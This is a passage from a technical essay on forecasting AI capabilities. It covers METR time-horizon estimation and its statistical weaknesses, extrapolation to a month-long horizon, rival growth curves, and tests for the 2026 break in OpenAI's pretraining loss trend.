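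Losses can be hard to compare between models even before reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. If a new method split the same code into 3 per cent fewer tokens, and the model assigned the whole text the same probability, a loss of 0.904 per token would become 0.932, a change as large as the difference in loss between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

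Kaplan adds that a developer facing a limit on loss could make the number worse without weakening the finished model, for instance by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining. Even without any such motive, a change of this kind would move the midpoint of the loss-to-accuracy curve, and a forecast based on older models would then be wrong. (His remaining objection concerns policy. A limit on pretraining could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier.)

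### How precise the loss forecast would have to be

An analyst can also use the logistic formula in reverse, to find how precisely they must know the loss. In the example with k = 12, predicting an accuracy of 50 per cent to within 5 points requires knowing the loss to within 0.017 nats, even if the midpoint is known exactly. In the language-model runs that Bryant and Liu reanalysed, the median spread between repeats of the same setting was 0.027 nats. When accuracy changes this steeply with loss, even a perfect scaling law may not predict a single run's score to within 5 points.

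A narrow loss interval is more useful when every plausible loss lies on a flat part of the curve. In the same example, if the loss range is 1.64 to 1.76, the model will almost certainly answer more than 90% of questions correctly, provided the curve holds for the new model. The interval can also help a laboratory compare two training recipes that use the same data, tokens and later training. In both cases, the analyst must first check the loss-to-accuracy curve on that task.

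The interval does not set an upper limit on a finished system's ability, because later training can raise it. On a straight line through GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, an error of 0.01 nats in the loss would change the capability score by about 4 points. The gap between GPT-4o and o3 is about six times as large, and even a perfect loss forecast would not have predicted it. A forecast based on loss should therefore specify the later training it assumes, and widen its range if that training may change.

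Forecasters can also replace loss with a measure of the finished system. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested two-step forecasts, which first predict a combined benchmark score or a rating based on human judgements and then use it to predict ability. Like time horizons, these measures include the effects of reinforcement learning, but forecasters must extrapolate a trend across models that differ in much more than scale.

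## Forecasting the length of tasks AI can do

Forecasts based on time horizons, the length of tasks AIs can do, don't have to convert loss into ability. METR introduced the measure in March 2025, and forecasters now extend its trend to predict when AIs will manage a month of skilled work. To do this, they need the current time horizon and its doubling time. METR's data constrain the doubling time more tightly than the current horizon. Forecasters also have to assume a shape for the curve beyond the data, and for distant milestones that shape matters more than either number.

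### How METR measures a horizon

METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from a second to 30 hours. METR times skilled professionals on the tasks and uses the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts as the length of each task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid human times for 29 per cent of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Each AI usually attempts every task six to eight times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.

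METR then fits a separate logistic curve to each AI's results:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50 per cent time horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80 per cent horizon, h/4^(1/β). For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the two horizons are about 12 hours and 1 hour 10 minutes, which makes β about 0.6.

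The tasks fall into about 80 families, each with between one and 20 similar tasks. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family, so a family of 16 counts four times as much as a single task. The confidence interval comes from a hierarchical bootstrap:

1. Draw families at random, with replacement.
2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks the same way.
3. Within each task drawn, draw attempts.
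4. Recompute the weights, refit the curve and record the horizon, then repeat.

As with checkpoints from one training run, resampling single attempts would make the interval much too narrow, because an AI tends to get the same result each time it tries a task. Nguyen and Fithian found that every attempt had the same result in 83 per cent of AI-task pairs, compared with about 60 per cent expected if attempts were independent.

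The intervals are wide. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, wrote in a note for METR that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which tightened the intervals. But AIs soon became too capable for even the larger suite to measure precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

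When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, it warned there that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR revised its time horizon plot in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the revision adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

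The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading AI's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line by least squares. A straight line on this graph means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

### How the analysis changes one AI's horizon

The bootstrap interval accounts for the choice of tasks but assumes that the logistic curve is right. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, tested that assumption in a March 2026 note for the organisation. He focused on Opus 4.6 because it was the AI closest to the upper limit of the task suite. With β at 0.6, its fitted curve still gives a 37 per cent chance of success on a 30-hour task. Hardly any data show where the AI starts to fail most of the time, so the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the formula.

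One result looks paradoxical. Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did, and its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The cause is the logistic curve's extreme confidence about very short tasks. If the curve gives a 99.9 per cent chance of success, a single failure costs it heavily in likelihood. To avoid such penalties, the fit chooses a shallower slope, and a shallower curve takes longer to come down to 50 per cent. Without the failures on short tasks, the curve can be steeper. (The 80 per cent horizon almost doubles, to more than two hours.)

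Barry tried about a dozen other curves and fitting methods, including some that allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. Among the reasonable ones, estimates of the 50 per cent horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5, and estimates of the 80 per cent horizon by a factor of about 2. The curve that best predicted results on families left out of the fit was a logistic with the same slope for every AI, which suggests that METR's data are too noisy to estimate a separate slope for each AI.

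| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | about 9 h |
| Corrected for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The fourth row shows that a few tasks can substantially change an AI's estimated horizon. METR has published about 15 per cent of its tasks. Leaving those out barely changes most AIs' horizons, but it cuts Opus 4.6's by 40 per cent. Nearly all of that drop comes from a handful of machine-learning research tasks, including one that Opus 4.6 always completed and Opus 4.5 never had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thinks the scores are genuine because Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this kind of optimisation problem.

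Barry points out that most of these alternatives give estimates within the bootstrap interval. But nearly all of them lower the estimate, whereas random errors could go either way. A forecast that starts from 12 hours therefore probably starts too high, though the same analyses would also lower the later points it is compared with.

### Noise in the human times

METR fits its curve as though the length of each task were known. Barry tested this assumption by comparing the times different people took to complete the same task, and by comparing experts' estimates with measured times for tasks that had both. About 80 per cent of individual times were within a factor of three of the task's typical time, and about 80 per cent of estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time.

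Noise of this size biases the horizons as well as making them less precise. Some of the tasks listed as longest are there because their measured times came out too high by chance, so an AI that passes them gets too much credit. Barry estimated the bias by adding more noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizon changed, and extrapolating back to zero noise. This gave the corrections in the table, which are rough because a comparable amount of added noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. A cruder check, capping every task at eight hours, lowered the recent horizons by 10 to 15 per cent.

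The doubling time is much less sensitive than the horizons themselves to uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, which widened the intervals for individual horizons by 14 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version.

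If every task takes half as long as METR estimates, every horizon halves, which lowers the line on the log plot without changing its slope. Forecast dates still move. A 2.3-fold change in the horizons is 1.2 doublings, which shifts a date by about five months at 4.3 months per doubling.

An error in METR's task times changes the slope only if it grows with the length of the task. Suppose the times are right for five-minute tasks but twice too high for eight-hour tasks. An AI series that appears to have gone from five minutes to eight hours has actually reached only four hours, which is 5.6 doublings instead of 6.6. A measured doubling time of 4.3 months would then actually be 5.1 months.

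This kind of error is plausible because people have timed so few of the long tasks. Barry estimates that they have timed about five of the longest 30. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR's stronger professionals took the harder tasks. Their times would then be too short for an average professional, and true growth would be faster than measured. Kwa also reports a colleague's warning that errors in the longest tasks could distort estimates of how much progress accelerated in 2025.

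### Human time and difficulty for an AI

Even when human times are measured perfectly, tasks that take people longer aren't always harder for AIs. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, used METR's results for 26 AIs to estimate how difficult each task was for AIs in general. They then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time. METR's method in effect assumes a straight line when human time is on a log scale.

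The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, meaning that a 30-minute task in the suite is, on average, hardly any harder for an AI than a two-minute one. A small gain in ability can therefore raise an AI's horizon from about two minutes to about 30, almost four doublings on METR's graph. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is a similar distance on the graph but takes a much larger gain in ability.

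Nguyen and Fithian tested two models with this flexible curve on task families left out of the fit. Both had better point estimates than the shared-slope logistic on all 12 measures of performance. Much of the gain came from AIs with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for those AIs lie outside METR's 95 per cent intervals. The change is smaller for the latest AIs.

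They also plotted their estimates of each AI's underlying ability, without converting them to minutes. After rescaling, this plot was almost identical to METR's own, and closer to it than their improved time horizons were. METR's line may therefore be a better record of general ability on these tasks than of the length of task an AI can do. This is reassuring for judging whether progress is steady, but less so for reading off a number of hours, which depends on how ability is converted to human time.

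Long forecasts require extrapolating a second curve, the conversion from ability to time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian studied tasks of up to 30 hours and see no reason why the nearly straight relation should continue for longer ones. If another flat stretch begins at 50 hours, horizons will rise sharply while ability improves at its usual rate. A steep stretch would make progress appear to stall.

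### From five hours to a working month

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, a milestone METR has used since its first forecast. If horizons keep doubling at a constant rate, the time until they reach H hours is

months = T·log₂(H/h₀)

where T is the doubling time and h₀ is the starting horizon. Going from 4 hours 49 minutes to 167 hours takes 5.1 doublings. In a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's recent data, Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated the doubling time at 4.3 months, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1. The forecast is then 22 months after the release of Opus 4.5, or September 2027.

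| What varies | Range | Months to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 22 |
| Doubling time | 3.7 to 5.1 months | 19–26 |
| Starting horizon | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 13–28 |

The starting point, which is how capable AIs are now, contributes about twice as much uncertainty as the doubling time. Only the error from the doubling time grows with the length of the extrapolation, as the error in slope does for scaling laws. It equals the error from the starting point after nearly 11 doublings, at a horizon of about four working years. For any nearer milestone, uncertainty about the starting point matters more.

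A forecaster can instead start from a line fitted to many AIs, in which the errors of the separate measurements partly cancel. Suppose METR has measured 15 AIs, released at even intervals over two years, and each horizon has an independent error of up to a factor of two either way, which Kwa describes as the historical norm. The formula for an extrapolated line then gives a 95 per cent interval for the doubling time of 3.7 to 5.1 months, the same as Moss's. The horizon the line gives at the date of the last release is uncertain by a factor of only 1.4. If that horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes, the forecast is that AIs will reach 167 hours 22 months later, give or take about five months. Starting from Opus 4.5 alone, and combining the errors in its horizon and in the doubling time, would give about eight months either way.

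Averaging over AIs can't remove the errors they share. All of them took the same tests, with task lengths based on the same people's times, so a suite with unusually easy long tasks would make every recent AI look more capable than it is. The five-month shift from a systematic error in human times would therefore add to the five months of noise.

METR bases its defence of the trend on the slope, which determines the doubling time. Kwa argues that the long-run doubling time matters more than any one AI's horizon, and that timing errors have little effect on it because the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. In METR's tests, adding random noise to the human times barely changed the results. However, the slope depends on the tasks of a few seconds or minutes that anchor the estimates for early AIs, and without those tasks the error bars become very wide.

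The slope also depends on which years go into the fit. METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025 was about seven months, and at that pace the 5.1 doublings would take 36 months, well outside every range in the table. (Whether the trend really sped up in 2024 is a question about a break.)

### Four curves through the same points

All of these ranges assume exponential growth, and Moss's main finding is that METR's data can't confirm it. In his model, a task's difficulty depends on how long it takes humans, plus a random amount, and an AI's ability depends on its release date. He let ability follow four curves over time. A straight line gives exponential growth in the horizon, and a quadratic gives growth faster than that. A power law can give faster or slower growth than exponential, and a saturating curve levels off.

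All four predicted individual held-out results about equally well and were about equally well calibrated, but their forecasts were far apart.

| Curve for ability | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
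| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The linear and quadratic curves reach the nearer milestone ten months apart and the further one two and a half years apart. Moss says that even for a given curve the intervals are too narrow, because he treated the human times as exact. He also tried a curve that reaches an infinite horizon on a definite date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from his prior, so the data contained almost no information about it.

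Moss's linear date for one month is a year later than the September 2027 worked out above, though both use a 4.3-month doubling time. Most of the gap probably comes from how he defines a month. If his month were 167 working hours, his forecast would imply a best horizon of only about 45 minutes in November 2025, far below what METR measured. A month of 720 clock hours would imply about three hours, which is much closer. Including nights and weekends in the month can therefore move the forecast date for a "one-month horizon" by nine months.

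Moss also claims that METR's 80 per cent horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. Suppose an AI has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at a task of average difficulty. If its chance is 99 per cent on the easier half of tasks of that length and 17 per cent on the harder half, its average success rate is 58 per cent. The horizon for 80 per cent success on a random task must therefore be much shorter. Moss puts it at 0.8 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with METR's 15.

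Kwa and Barry replied that METR's curve already averages over easy and hard tasks, because it is fitted to all the attempts at each length, and Moss withdrew his description of what METR computes. Barry had also built a Bayesian model that averages over tasks, and its 80 per cent horizons for recent AIs were about twice METR's. He suspects that Moss's model treats errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty. Both models are careful and use nearly the same data, but their 80 per cent horizons differ by more than a factor of ten, so that horizon is too uncertain to plan around. On the linear trend, switching from an average task to a random one delays a one-month horizon at 80 per cent success from February 2029 to October 2030.

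### An S-curve and its test

The clearest case for a slowdown is the S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's time horizons in February 2026. They placed its inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, on 6 June 2025. METR had argued that an S-curve fitted badly because growth showed no sign of slowing.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides measured error differently. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts equally whether the horizon is ten seconds or two hours. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. An error on GPT-2, whose horizon is a few seconds, then adds almost nothing to the total, and the fit depends almost entirely on the last few AIs. Their curve had less than a tenth of the squared error of METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because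 METR fitted its curve to a different target.

Their curve implies a specific ceiling, because an S-curve of this kind is exactly halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons for the AIs of that summer. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, had one of 1 hour 50 minutes. Doubling these puts the ceiling between about 3 hours and 3 hours 40 minutes.

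Opus 4.5's estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes was above that ceiling, although its interval reached well below it. Opus 4.6 clearly exceeded the ceiling. METR published its horizon eleven days after the date on the preprint, and even the lower end of the interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling, as is the lowest of Barry's corrected figures, at just over five hours. The early data could not show where the curve would turn, just as early data cannot show where an epidemic will peak.

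This refutes one S-curve but not the idea of a plateau, since Moss's saturating curve fitted data that included later AIs. Ge and colleagues' second model treats ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for the reasoning training added since late 2024. They prove that a product of several staggered S-curves looks exponential at first, grows more slowly as each technology matures, and levels off after the last one. If this model is right, the past trend depended on new breakthroughs arriving in time, and it will continue only if they keep coming.

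The second model put the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026, and its forecast stayed close to METR's until about July. METR's November finding of continued exponential gains is therefore evidence against the model, though only a few months of data come after the two forecasts diverge. A supporter could also attribute those gains to another breakthrough. Later horizons can't test the model unless it specifies beforehand what counts as a breakthrough.

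### If each doubling gets easier

There is also an argument for faster growth. An AI that could do anything a person can, given enough time, would have no longest task, so its horizon would be infinite. If such an AI is possible, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially. A simple way to model this is to let each doubling take r times as long as the one before. If the first takes T months, n doublings take

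T(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

With r = 1 this becomes nT, ordinary exponential growth. Starting from 4 hours 49 minutes with T = 4.3, small changes in r have these effects:

| r | Months to 167 hours | Months to 125 working years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 18 | 35 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 47 |
| 1.00 | 22 | 67 |
| 1.05 | 24 | 99 |
| 1.10 | 27 | 148 |

Over five doublings, the difference between r = 0.95 and r = 1 is about two months, which is less than the noise in METR's data, but over nearly 16 doublings it grows to 20 months. With r = 0.90, the horizon becomes infinite after 43 months, while with r = 1.10, reaching the 125-year horizon takes more than 12 years. The exponent p in the epidemic models behaved the same way.

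The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has a parameter like r in its model. Kwa notes that changing this parameter can move the forecast date of the first AI able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data to estimate it with. A single date from such a model therefore mostly reflects the forecasters' judgement about r.

The group has since brought its forecasts forward because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly thanks to AI. In August, the most bullish member gave an AI better than any human AI researcher a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect one at some point in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows progress down. METR's estimate concerns the process behind the trend, so forecasters can use it to distinguish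 between curves that fit the past horizons equally well.

### What a month-long horizon would mean

An AI with a 167-hour horizon might still be unable to take over a month of somebody's job. The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an AI works alone, since AIs usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions. Its human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and a person who already knew the code would be quicker. Most month-long jobs involve working with other people, and Kwa says no task in the suite tests that. So there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project without a manager.

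The 50 per cent threshold is too low for many uses. Kwa notes that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98 per cent or more. To measure a 99 per cent horizon, METR would need around 300 varied tasks at each length, more than its whole suite contains, and almost all of them would have to be free of mistakes. If 2 per cent of the tasks were broken, no AI could score above 98 per cent and every 99 per cent horizon would be zero.

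Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics and software, but horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. If horizons on those tasks doubled as quickly as in software, they would reach any given milestone 23 to 29 months later. That delay is longer than the central forecast of the time needed to reach a 167-hour horizon.

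In its November update, METR looked at work whose quality a program can't check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, present results from public AIs on abilities that matter for AI research, and conclude that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that in one test, AIs designed new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, AIs graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Reinforcement learning works best, and time horizons are easiest to measure, on tasks where a program can check the answer, so the trend in time horizons may overstate progress on tasks that depend on judgement.

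## When the trend itself changes

Forecasters build most prediction intervals from the residuals of earlier models. If a dozen models scattered around a line by 0.02 nats, forecasters assume that the next one will scatter by about as much around the same line. A later change in whatever produced the line doesn't affect those residuals, so they can't be used to estimate how likely a change is or how large it would be. Adding more old data can even mislead forecasters, because it narrows the interval without reducing the risk of a change.

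### Breaks in scale and breaks in time

A scaling curve breaks when the same training recipe starts to behave differently at a new scale. A broken power law describes this kind of break, and a laboratory can check for it by training models on either side. A trend over time breaks when the recipe or the budget changes, and a laboratory can't check for that in the same way.

A time trend can bend while the scaling law stays intact. If loss follows the power law with a floor, its slope over time is

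dL/dt = −α(L − E)·g

where g is the yearly growth of ln C. With steady growth in compute, g is constant and the fall slows down as the loss approaches its floor. For the fall to speed up, compute must grow faster or the recipe must improve.

### OpenAI's losses in 2026

In November 2026 Pachocki published the log-perplexity (the pretraining loss) of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text from the company's own code. Cotra and colleagues fitted the 13-model series with two straight segments that meet at a break, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The slope is about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and 0.156 afterwards, roughly seven times as steep.

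Nine months after the break, the loss would have fallen by 0.017 nats on the old slope and by 0.117 on the new one, so a forecast from the old line would be 0.10 nats too high. Suppose that the old line was fitted to ten models evenly spaced over the three and a half years before the break, with noise of 0.02 nats. The 95 per cent prediction interval for a new model at nine months would be ±0.058 nats, and the actual loss would be well outside it. Before about the fifth month, however, the loss would still be within the interval, and a new model would look like an ordinary good result.

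The early segment is not very straight. According to overfeed.news, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, which is as much as the early line falls in three and a half years. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that the loss then hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The early line's fall of 0.022 a year therefore averages an early drop and a long flat stretch, and it would be smaller without GPT-3.5.

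The estimate of the later slope uses less than a year of releases. If four models appeared at three-month intervals from the break onwards, with the same noise, the 95 per cent range for the later slope would be 0.09 to 0.23 nats a year, even if the noise level were known exactly. The date of the break would be uncertain by about three and a half months in either direction. The ratio of the slopes is even less certain, because calculating it means dividing by the earlier slope, which is small and uncertain. METR now puts the later fall at four to ten times the earlier rate, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The absolute slopes are more useful for forecasting than the ratio.

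Anthropic's figures provide a partial check. Kaplan published the company's loss curve in December, and Techkoll reports METR's reading of it. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was flat.

### Rival explanations

The horizontal axis is a date, so the series cannot refute a scaling law in compute. Suppose the floor on OpenAI's test data is 0.50, the loss at the break was 0.90 and α is 0.10. A fall of 0.117 nats then takes 32 times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for efficiency gains). The fall expected at the old pace over the same nine months would have taken 1.5 times as much. Training runs with eight times the compute and algorithms four times as efficient would produce the whole drop without any change in α. Raschka has asked for the same plot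 with training FLOPs on the horizontal axis, which would settle much of the argument.

Evidence on compute is indirect. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs to train, often far less. This shows that leading models do not need enormous runs, but it concerns another company and does not show how fast compute grew. Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that compute growth has not accelerated. That may be true of total compute even if one laboratory suddenly puts more of its chips into a single run.

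Gains from better algorithms are hard to separate from gains from compute, because some algorithms bring substantial gains only in large runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a new network design that improves performance as much as multiplying compute by 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOPs and by 4 at 10²⁵ FLOPs. An analyst who measured the design's benefit in small runs would attribute most of its gain at large scale to compute.

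A third possibility is that AI systems are speeding up research. The main evidence comes from Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that the company has already passed its own two-part test for such an acceleration. Progress must be at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI automating that research rather than from compute or other inputs. Her source is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence could also plausibly be interpreted in several ways. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks the use of coding agents, the lines of code changed and the number of experiments, but more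 activity need not mean faster progress.

This explanation of OpenAI's break has a timing problem. A model released in early 2026 uses research from 2025 or before, when AI agents were weaker. Agents could more easily explain why the fall continued than why it began.

The simplest account is that OpenAI released a backlog of research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra were probably five or six months apart, long enough for a large training run, which outsiders estimate takes three to four months. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim it is certain. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting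 pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe how the same mechanism could operate in the future. If companies agreed to a limit on loss but kept improving their algorithms, the unused improvements would build up, and lifting the limit could bring very fast catch-up growth.

If the backlog account is right, and two years of stored progress and nine months of new progress together lowered the loss by 0.117 nats, the underlying rate is roughly 0.117/2.75, or about 0.043 nats a year. The loss should fall at about that rate once the backlog is used up. A year later, it would be about 0.11 nats higher than extrapolating the new slope would give.

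| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What to expect next |
|---|---|---|
| Larger runs | Old and new models lie on one curve against FLOPs | A fast fall for as long as compute grows this quickly |
| Better algorithms | The new recipe beats the old one at the same large scale | Depends on further discoveries |
| AI-assisted research | Gains at fixed compute keep speeding up as agents improve | A fast or steepening fall |
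| A backlog | Most of the gain comes from ideas dating from 2024 and 2025 | A return to about 0.04 nats a year |
| The test or the data | Little improvement on other held-out text | Little change in ability |

The last row reflects two doubts about the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned the shape of the curve is an artefact, and adds that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small. The blog calls this an unlikely explanation for the break. The set is also all code, so a higher share of code in the training data would lower the loss without an equal improvement elsewhere.

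The break is harder to interpret because, according to Techkoll, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index bends at the corresponding time. In a research note, METR staff suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens, so benchmark scores can rise while loss barely moves. OpenAI's models may have relied on this skill before 2026 and on better pretraining since. The explanation fits the pattern, but METR presents it as a hypothesis.

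### The speed-up of 2024

An earlier break appeared in measures of capability. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index grew about 90 per cent faster from April 2024 than in the two years before. METR's time horizons also grew faster, doubling about every four months since 2024 compared with about every seven over the long run, a 75 per cent increase in speed. Epoch's fit to the horizons gives an increase of only 40 per cent, starting in October 2024. The estimated size of the change depends on where analysts put the break and which earlier years they use for comparison.

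The change in both fits is associated with reasoning models, but the dates match only roughly. OpenAI's first such model, o1-preview, came out in September 2024, five months after the break in the index. The early scores are also imprecise. GPT-4's first version scores 125.8, with an interval from 114.6 to 132.7, which is wider than a year of progress at the recent pace.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight curves predicted four measures of AI capabilities. It fitted each curve to early data, predicted the following months, then added a data point and repeated the process. On the index, the time horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks, the best predictions came from two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well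 on individual measures, so these data don't show whether progress sped up suddenly or gradually.

The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 test, showed no acceleration. The test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The result may mean that the acceleration was confined to mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. An acceleration may also have gone undetected, because the measure covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared.

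Combining data from several laboratories can hide which one's trend changed. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) separates the index by company and finds that only OpenAI's scores sped up in 2024, while Anthropic's sped up in late 2025, each by a factor of about two. Each company may have accelerated once, when it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, applying a fourfold speed-up to the original industry trend would count the same innovation twice, and the case that AI-assisted research caused Anthropic's acceleration would be weaker. The separate series are sparse and noisy, however.

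### Tests for a break and their false alarms

A test for a break compares one line with two. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Epoch used for one of its eight curves, is

BIC = n·ln(SSR/n) + k·ln n

for n points, k fitted constants and a sum of squared residuals SSR. The analyst picks the version with the lower BIC. Joined segments add two constants, the change in slope and its date. With 13 points, the break has to cut the squared error by about a third to be worth those two constants.

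Noise alone will often produce an apparent break, since the analyst searches every date for the best one. For 13 points scattered around a perfectly straight line, the test finds a break roughly one time in six. To set a safer threshold, the analyst can simulate many unbroken series with the same dates and noise, find the best break in each, and accept the break in the real data only if it improves the fit by more than 95 per cent of the simulated breaks do. A stricter threshold also misses more real breaks, or detects them later. OpenAI's break is about five times the noise assumed above, so it is unlikely to be a false alarm.

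Even when a trend really has changed, a forecaster may misjudge the shape of the change. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's capabilities with different selections of models. A jump at the first of the company's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, matched the data quite well. A jump raises every later forecast by the same amount, whereas a steeper slope adds more each year, so attributing a jump to the slope makes long-range forecasts too high.

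A forecaster who accepts a break and adopts the new line also has a less precise estimate of the slope. In the example above, the 95 per cent range is ±0.013 nats a year for the early slope and ±0.07 for the later one, about five times as wide.

### A prior for the next break

Statistical tests can detect breaks that have already happened. Forecasting future breaks requires an estimate of how often they occur, and the record is short. Suppose it contains one break in four years. With a weak prior, the chance of another is 28 per cent in the next year and 46 per cent in the next two. The 95 per cent credible interval for the rate runs from one break every 37 years to more than one a year. How many breaks to count is also a matter of judgement, because the breaks in Epoch's index and METR's horizons probably share a cause, and analysts tend to study series that already appear to contain a break.

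Allowing for a change in the trend can make a forecast much less certain. The recent estimate of the doubling time for METR's time horizons is 3.7 to 5.1 months. If the doubling time stays constant within that range, two years bring 4.7 to 6.5 doublings, and task length grows by a factor of 26 to 90. If it instead starts at 4.3 months, and breaks in the trend occur once every four years on average, each equally likely to double or halve the speed of growth, the range is about four times as wide. Allowing for at most one break, the 95 per cent range is then 3.1 to 10.6 doublings, or growth by a factor of 8 to 1,500.

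The middle 50 per cent of the forecast hardly changes, because the most likely outcome is still that the trend does not break. Nearly the same range as before can therefore be used to plan for the typical case, but not for the worst case.

### Giving old data less weight

A forecaster can instead give older data less weight, without deciding whether a break has occurred. The table shows three ways of doing this, applied to a series like OpenAI's, with evenly spaced models and a slope that changes from 0.022 to 0.156 nats a year nine months before the end.

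| Data used | Estimated slope (nats a year) | Standard error, compared with the full fit |
|---|---|---|
| All four and a quarter years, equal weight | 0.033 | 1 |
| All years, weight halving every six months | 0.063 | 2.3 times |
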